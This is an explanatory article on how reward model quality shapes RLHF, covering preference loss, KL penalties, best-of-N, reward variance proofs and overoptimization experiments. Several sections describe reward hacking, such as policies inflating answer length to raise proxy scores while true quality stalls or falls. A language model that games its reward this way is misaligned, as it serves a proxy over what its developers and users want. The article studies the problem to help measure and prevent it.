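# How reward model quality shapes RLHF, and how extra preference data improves reward models

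## How a reward model steers RLHF training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Nobody has a formula for a helpful or well-phrased answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses a large collection of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The reward model then gives the language model's responses numerical scores in place of people, and RLHF trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

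*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. The early applications were often control problems. RLHF became widely known in late 2022 with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

In the last stage of RLHF, the language model learns almost entirely from the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives high scores to the wrong responses, no other training signal in that stage favors the right ones.

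### The pipeline

The standard recipe follows InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. The recipe starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate good written answers. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, which here means the language model choosing what to write.

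The starting policy then answers each prompt in a set several times, and people compare the answers. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce this to better or worse before training. The label is relative, so if both responses are wrong, it marks only the less bad one.

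The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs and trains the policy against that reward model. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for its reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The number of pairs in a preference dataset can overstate how much information it holds. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. Ten thousand pairs hold much less information if they come from a few hundred prompts than if they come from ten thousand.

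Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons to train a separate reward model. Learning from labeled pairs is an ordinary supervised problem, so the usual tools apply. The policy can train on prompts that nobody has labeled. Developers can also test the reward model by itself, before any policy has trained on it, which makes reward model quality measurable.

### From comparisons to scores

A typical reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a different output. A small added layer reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and returns one number, r. The labels contain no numbers, however, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

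P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

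Training minimizes the logistic loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31. The strength of the correction equals the probability that the reward model assigns to the rejected response being better, so it is 27% of the maximum in the first case and 73% in the second. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a wrong label causes the strongest correction when the reward model had ordered the pair correctly.

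The single number also doesn't show how much labelers disagree. A gap of 1 between two responses might mean that all labelers slightly preferred the higher-scoring one, or that 27 people in 100 firmly prefer the lower-scoring one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list compressing varied human values into one score as one of the basic sources of error in RLHF.

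### Training the policy against the score

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores the response as a whole. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely. Originally, this algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The process repeats over thousands of batches.

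Left unchecked, the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads terribly. Lambert lists repeated phrases, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the full objective is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where x is a prompt and y a response that the policy writes. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each response that the trained policy writes, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, and then averages. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the trained policy often writes things that the starting policy would almost never have written. The constant β sets the price of moving.

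*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact solution to this objective, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If the starting policy writes two responses equally often and their scores are 1 point apart, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. At the lower β, a gap that represents a 73% majority among labelers becomes a near-certain preference. The same happens when the gap is a mistake by the reward model. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution but move toward it.

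### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, with no reinforcement learning and no change to the policy's weights. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. Researchers like the method because it lets them test a reward model with little compute.

Best-of-N still changes which responses come out, so it has a KL divergence from the starting policy, and a short argument gives its size. Line up all the responses that the policy might write from lowest score to highest, and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's place in the line. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of N samples lies below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the best sample has density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. The average of log u for the best sample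 is −1/N, and so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The value grows slowly with N, reaching about 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and about 10 at 60,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. It is very close to the true divergence when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice among the N samples, as with long free-form answers. It is a poor estimate when there are few possible responses. For a policy with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

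KL figures are also not comparable between methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization. A PPO run at 10 nats has therefore undergone much less optimization than a best-of-N experiment at 10 nats.

### What ranking accuracy measures

The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training that it ranks in the same order as the labels. Guessing gives 50%. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several designs on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general-purpose comparisons, and most reached about 73 to 74% on held-out pairs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report 61.5% on human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, 70%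 on technical questions and 80% on a synthetic dialogue set. Reward models can't reach 100% on human labels because people disagree. Mahan and colleagues cite earlier work that put agreement between experts at around 80%.

Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged, but the policy then trains as if β were a tenth of its value. Training therefore also depends on the reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the policy's own responses.

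The source of the responses in the test pairs also matters. On-policy responses are sampled from the policy in training, while off-policy responses come from elsewhere, such as other companies' models or an old dataset. For preference data, the term is used more loosely, and responses from a recent version of the same model count as on-policy. Models differ in their phrasing and typical errors, so a reward model can rank one model's answers well and another's badly. Lambert reports that on-policy pairs are particularly important for effective RLHF. But training changes the policy, so pairs that were on-policy at the start become less so with every update.

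### Overoptimization and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the gold reward is what the developer actually wants. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step, so experiments often use a fixed, stronger reward model as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used this method to trace the gold reward's rise and later fall.

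Overoptimization differs from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy rewards even on new prompts, but it has learned to maximize a reward that differs slightly from human preferences.

Reward hacking is the corresponding behavior. Wang and colleagues use the term for optimization that shifts probability toward outputs that maximize the proxy reward while making the true reward worse. They treat the two terms as near-synonyms, as do many papers, but it helps to distinguish the stage of training from what the policy does during it.

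The standard example is a reward model that favors long answers. It can learn this preference from its training data. In the training set that *RRM* (2024) examined, the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. Always picking the longer response would therefore be about 60% accurate on that data, and a reward model can learn to use that rule.

Singhal and colleagues found that their reward model's scores for answers to open-ended questions correlated strongly with length (0.72). Reinforcement learning raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. When they sorted the answers into bands of similar length, only 2% of the total reward gain came from improvement within bands, and the rest came from answers moving into longer bands. When they rebalanced the preference data so that length no longer predicted the label, the reward model's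 ranking accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so very little of its accuracy had come from anything other than length.

That is the most extreme result among their three datasets. On technical questions, slightly more than half of the reward gain survived the same test. Longer answers can also be better. AI judges standing in for people preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 58% of the time, and they preferred those of a policy trained on length alone, with no reward model, 56% of the time. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, call length bias a significant example of reward hacking. This experiment does not quite prove reward hacking in the strict sense, since the judges saw an improvement and may themselves favor length. It does show that, on the most extreme dataset, nearly all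 of the optimization went into length, which is a crude feature.

Developers have since tried to correct length bias, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer or a padded correct one nearly three times as long. An older model showed the bias, usually ranking padded correct answers above wrong ones but performing at chance when the correct answer was concise. Several leading newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, erred in the opposite direction and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

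### Reward models that write out a judgment

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they take in text and return one number. Generative reward models are language models that write their judgment as text, usually after reading both responses side by side. Some name the better response immediately, and others first write a critique or a chain of reasoning. RLHF training can still turn these judgments into rewards by comparing each new response with a fixed reference response, taking the probability p that the new one is judged better, and using log(p / (1 − p)) as the reward. A 73% probability gives a reward of about 1, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

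*CAMEL* (2026) describes a trade-off in which scalar models are efficient and stable but give no reasons for their scores, while generative judges use more compute as they write more tokens. That extra compute matters a lot in RLHF, where every response in every batch needs a score.

In experiments by Mahan and colleagues, an off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters agreed with 52% of the UltraFeedback labels when it had to answer directly and 68% when it reasoned first. After training on the pairs, the best generative versions only matched the scalar model, at 73 to 74%, but they were clearly more accurate on pairs unlike the training data. Lambert's textbook says that generative reward models tend to lag behind on benchmarks, but that depends on the benchmark. In *Think Twice* (2025), a scalar model of 70 billion parameters beats a reasoning model of 14 billion on RewardBench, 95.1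 to 92.1, but trails it on RM-Bench, 70.9 to 85.9, and on RMB, 70.5 to 74.7.

### Where the extra data comes from

As of 2026, Lambert describes learned reward models as one part of a larger training process, useful for style and other qualities that no rule can check. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code instead uses rewards that a program computes by checking the answer. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Lambert judges slightly weaker than reinforcement learning but much simpler.

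Those who do train a reward model can add preference pairs from three sources:

- Human labels: people compare two responses, at a cost of roughly a dollar to more than ten dollars each.
- AI labels: a language model makes the comparison, for less than a cent.
- Generated pairs: a model writes one response to be better than the other, for instance by answering once with an instruction in view and once without it.

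Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but high systematic bias. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but does not remove a bias that all the labels share.

So the two links to test are whether a better reward model gives a better policy and whether more preference data gives a better reward model.

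## Proofs about reward errors and their effect on training

Every learned reward model makes errors, but the same average error can do no harm in one training run and ruin another. Recent proofs show why, although most concern policies much simpler than a language model.

### When low error guarantees a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, warn that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is how much less gold reward a policy gets than the best possible policy.

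A low enough reward model error guarantees a good policy if the training data cover every possible response. Suppose that each response has probability at least p in the data, and that the reward model's average error on the data is ε. If the policy chooses a response that is worse than the best one by a margin m, the reward model must have scored the worse response at least as high. Its errors on those two responses then add up to at least m and contribute at least p × m to the average error, so m can't exceed ε/p. With p = 1% and ε = 0.001, the chosen response is at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

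Language doesn't meet the condition, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so p is effectively zero for any real dataset. Suppose 1 training response in 10,000 is of some odd kind, and the reward model overrates this kind by a full point but scores everything else perfectly. Its average error is only 0.0001, but if the policy learns to write only the odd kind, the reward model will score every response a full point too high.

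*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound on this gap that combines the reward model's squared error on its own training data with a coefficient for how far the policy's responses have moved from that data. The coefficient amplifies the error. In the example of the odd responses, the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.01. The policy writes the odd kind 10,000 times as often as they appear in the data, which amplifies the error by √10,000, or 100. The product is 1, which is exactly the error on the policy's responses.

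*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret itself in a similar way, by an error term and a coverage factor. The error term shrinks as labels accumulate. The coverage factor depends on whether the labeled responses include those the policy will later produce, and it can be arbitrarily large. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore reduces the error term but does not improve coverage.

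In principle, the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the ideal policy under the penalty makes no response more than exp(2/β) times as likely as it was at the start. At β = 1 this factor is about 7, which gives a useful guarantee when the comparisons come from the starting policy. At β = 0.05 it is about 2 × 10^17, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

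### Reward variance and the speed of training

Coverage bounds concern the policy that training eventually reaches, but real training runs stop early, so how fast the policy improves also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

The quantity that matters in their proof is the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy, it is

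reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score)²

where both averages run over the responses y that the policy writes to x. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Ranking accuracy ignores these gaps.

PPO and its relatives are policy gradient methods, which means that they change the policy's weights in whatever direction raises the average score fastest. The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. A higher logit makes the response more likely. Leaving out the KL penalty, training changes each logit at the rate

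π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the response's current probability. A response gains quickly only if the policy already writes it fairly often and its score stands out. If all the common responses score about the same, hardly anything changes.

Razin and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on training time. The time until the gold reward, or any other reward, rises by a given amount is at least

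constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the logits are to the model's weights. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. For tabular policies they proved a stronger version with an exponent of −1/2. A small slope at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the slope might quickly steepen. The proof rules that out by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well. The bound works in one direction only, since low variance guarantees slow training but high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

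An example with four responses shows how this can favor a bad reward model. The policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never writes D. One reward model compresses the scores of the three common responses, and another ranks half of the pairs in the wrong order.

| Response | Probability at the start | Gold reward | Compressed reward model | Misordered reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
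| A | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | one in a million | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The compressed reward model ranks all six pairs correctly. The misordered model correctly ranks only the three pairs that include A, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But nearly all of the compressed model's reward range separates D from the rest, and the policy almost never writes D. So the compressed model's reward variance is about 0.00007, against 0.13 for the misordered model. By the rate formula, the gold reward at first rises 35 times as fast with the misordered model.

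A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes A only 37% of the time under the compressed model, barely more than at the start, and 99.9% of the time under the misordered model.

Razin and colleagues proved that such pairs of reward models exist for any tabular starting policy. One is perfectly accurate but takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward. The other has an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of responses (50% with four responses, as in the example), yet produces the same gain in a time inversely proportional to the starting probability of some good response. Their general theorem covers almost any two accuracies, so there are both fast and slow reward models at nearly every level of accuracy. The fast ones must still give a good response a clearly higher reward than the other responses.

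The best reward model also differs from policy to policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, a formal proof and a worked example, and a reward model gives 1 to the proof and −1 to everything else. If a policy writes the proof 10% of the time, the reward variance is 0.36 and training is quick. If another policy writes it once in a million samples, the variance is 0.000004 and training stalls. A reward model that rewards only the worked example might train the second policy quickly and the first slowly, so neither reward model is better in general.

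None of this applies to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the response with the highest gold reward among the N, so no reward model can do better. With N = 4 in the example above, the compressed model yields an average gold reward of 0.72 and the misordered one 0.65, even though the compressed model is worse for training. A best-of-N test therefore can't reveal that weakness.

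### Testing the theory on Pythia

To test the theory on language models, Razin and colleagues used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and relabeled the UltraFeedback comparisons with it. Their starting policy was a fine-tuned version of the open model Pythia-2.8B. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts each, varying the share of prompts whose two responses came from the starting policy from 100% to 0%. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses. The sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks responses to the same prompt.

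| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
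| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They first put all the scores on a common scale, with a variance of 1 across all prompts and responses, so the variances in the table are the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For the gold reward, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which are useless for training because the policy can't choose its prompts.

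The policy then trained for six epochs (three full passes over the prompts) with RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less compute. Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy.

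These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on six reward models. Among the five trained ones, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so those five can't be used to separate their effects. The two diverge only in the sixth model, which the researchers built for that purpose. They also repeated the experiment in four variations on a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and found weaker correlations with variance each time.

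| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different way of normalizing scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward model's prompts | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

In one variation, accuracy predicts the gain better than variance does. The average of accuracy and variance, using both on-policy and off-policy accuracy, predicts the gain well in four of five settings. This fits the theory better than variance alone would, because variance determines how fast the policy can move and accuracy determines whether it moves in a useful direction.

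Accuracy also matters more as training continues. When policies were trained on learned reward models, the gold reward leveled off sooner than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

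In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several small policies with each of four public reward models. RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised gold reward the most for a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, by 0.32 against 0.28 for the runner-up, but it came last for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest proxy reward gains in nearly every case. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses and never produced the largest gold reward gain.

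How to raise reward variance is an open question. Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises it but also amplifies the noise in the training signal, and made no difference to the trends in preliminary tests. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading out the scores within each group of sampled responses while keeping their average and order. This may speed up training, but it adds no information about which response is better, so it can also widen the gaps between wrongly ordered responses.

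### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance summarizes a reward model in one number. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead study how the gold reward changes when the reward model scores one particular response wrongly. They sort these errors into three groups.

One familiar harmful error is to score a bad response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm if the starting policy generates that response more often than the best one.

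Some reward errors are benign. Training generally makes a response less likely if it scores below the policy's starting average, and how far below makes little difference. The exception is the best response, because the policy would fail to learn it if it scored below that average. Errors on responses that the policy almost never generates are also benign, at least for a while.

That last result is compatible with the coverage bounds, where rare responses caused the problem, because it applies to shorter training. Coverage bounds allow for a policy that has already moved to the rare responses, while Shang and colleagues prove that moving there takes time. The condition for their guarantee quickly becomes hard to meet, because the starting probability it permits for misjudged responses shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of their setting, no logit can move by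 more than 1.5 in three of their units of time. To keep the policy within 1% of where the gold reward would have taken it over that period, the misjudged responses must start with a probability of about 10^−15 or less.

Beneficial errors are more surprising. In these, the reward model gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one. One of the paper's simulations has five possible responses. The best has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a gold reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%, and three bad ones each have a gold reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average gold reward at the start is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.

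Suppose first that training uses the gold reward. By the rate formula, the logit of the best response rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and that of the mediocre response at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The best response becomes less likely at first, despite having the highest score, because the mediocre response gains so much more. Once the bad responses have disappeared, the average score is close to 0.8 and there is little left to gain. If the policy then writes the mediocre response 97% of the time and the best one 3%, the logit of the best response rises at only about 0.006. The policy still improves, but so slowly that training may end before the best response becomes common.

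Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The initial average score becomes −0.9. The logit of the best response rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and all the others fall, so the policy moves directly toward the best response.

Starting reward variance would have predicted the opposite, since it is 0.82 under the gold reward and 0.19 under the faulty one. But by the time the policy has settled on the mediocre response, the variance under the gold reward has fallen to about 0.001. Training can therefore stall midway even if reward variance is high at the start.

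Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If q is the starting probability of the best response, training on the gold reward takes at least a constant times q^(−14/13), while training with the beneficial error takes at most a constant times 1/q. As q approaches zero, the difference between these bounds grows without limit, but their ratio grows slowly. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 3 when q is one in a million. The true delay may well be longer than this minimum, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is large relative to the training time with the beneficial error.

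*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion in a similar setting. The starting policy writes a second-best response only twice as often as the best one, and all other responses earn no reward. Training must still pass through a stage where the best response is exponentially less well covered before it reaches a near-optimal policy. The average reward rises while coverage collapses, so a developer could not detect the problem from the reward curve.

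### From simplified policies to language models

The cube-root bound on training time applies to language models as they are, but its constant depends on how sensitive the logits are to the weights throughout training. If this sensitivity grew a lot, the bound would be weak. Razin and colleagues take their correlations as evidence that this doesn't happen in practice.

The other results on training speed assume simpler, tabular policies, in which learning to write one response doesn't make a close paraphrase more likely. Shang and colleagues relax this assumption by describing each response with a list of features, so that training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. If the mediocre and best responses have opposed features, the trap gets worse and the policy may never escape. The conclusion can reverse if their features are similar, because learning the mediocre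 response can then help the policy reach the best one, and punishing it may keep the policy from ever getting there. A mediocre essay and an excellent one on the same subject presumably have a lot in common, so it would be rash to mark down mediocre answers based on this theory.

The proofs also assume exact gradients, which account for every possible response at every step, whereas real training uses a few samples. The Pythia runs drew two responses per prompt, and two samples miss a response with a probability of 5% about 90% of the time. Sampling probably makes rare good responses harder to find. When Shang and colleagues repeated their simulation with sampled gradients, the mediocre response still delayed training. *MMR1* (2025), which concerns reasoning about images and text, proves a complementary result for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that uses samples. The expected improvement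 in the training reward at each step is at least proportional to the variance of that reward, but the training reward may not be the gold reward.

The proofs also leave out interactions between prompts. The analysis of individual errors has only one prompt, and a tabular policy learns each prompt separately. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so progress on one prompt could help it get unstuck on another, or cause it to get stuck there.

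Shang and colleagues found the trap in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave it prompts with two additional instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and a program checked whether each response complied. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and another gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both, but not reliably. In one setting, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of instructions, half points worked well even though one instruction was much easier.

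The theorems also don't show how common these problems are. They prove by construction that a perfectly accurate reward model can make policy training slow, but experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary training on preference pairs produces a reward model like that.

### Harm-aware accuracy

If some ranking errors do no harm, a good measure of a reward model should ignore them. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

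r(rejected) < the larger of r(chosen) and the policy's average score on that prompt

Suppose the chosen response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3, and the policy's responses 0.5 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will make both responses less likely anyway. Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy, as it should according to the theory, and requires a few sampled responses per prompt (ten in the experiments).

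They tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually sacrificed less gold reward. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving less weight to response pairs the policy was unlikely to generate didn't consistently help. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no instruction tuning, the two accuracies were almost identical because the rejected responses rarely scored below the policy's average.

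One of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows how much neither measure captures.

| Policy | Gold reward gain with internlm2-1_8b-reward | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 2.01 to 2.26 |

One of the 13 reward models was narrowly the best for training OLMo but made two of the other language models much worse. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained Llama-3.2-1B to its starting version in only 0.9% of comparisons. The reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy was tied for eighth for Llama-3.2-1B and sixth for Qwen. A developer relying on either measure would have had no reason to suspect that this reward model would do such damage.

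## Experiments with a simulated annotator

A large, fixed reward model that defines the gold reward can also replace the human labelers. This simulated annotator labels pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the policy trains against one of them. Because the annotator can score any response, the gold reward can be measured at any stage. Razin and colleagues used this design for their Pythia runs.

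### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues introduced the design. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as better, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty.

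Two simple formulas fit the resulting gold rewards. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b is how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain.

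The best-of-N curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). Here is the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are invented coefficients:

| Samples (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Past 150 samples, drawing more makes the answers worse. A better reward model, with b = 0.125, would double the maximum gain from 1 to 2, but reaching it would take 24 million samples, too many to be practical. At 150 samples, the better model would raise the gain from 1 to 1.5.

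The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and the gain there is b × d. It then falls more gently than the best-of-N curve, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance rather than twice. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, which makes overfitting a concern. But they chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well.

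Gao and colleagues also suggest why there are two terms. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, each point of proxy reward gained would bring half a point of gold reward. This kind of error lowers *a*, but the gold reward would still keep rising. For it to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, longer answers might be better up to the lengths seen in the training data but not beyond them. They attribute *b* mainly to errors like this. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, and for reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for reward models of all sizes.

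In these experiments, the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings.

The rise and fall also appears without a simulated annotator or a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies directly on human comparisons of summaries, using DPO and two similar methods, and GPT-4 judged the results. Performance rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model, and runs with a loose KL constraint often peaked after only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fit about equally well.

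### More comparisons or more passes

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

One possible explanation is that a small dataset gives the reward model too few training steps. A test of this explanation compared four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693.

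| Training data | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold reward after optimization, while the 8,000 distinct comparisons raised it substantially. The reward models lacked information about the annotator's preferences, which repeating the same comparisons can't provide.

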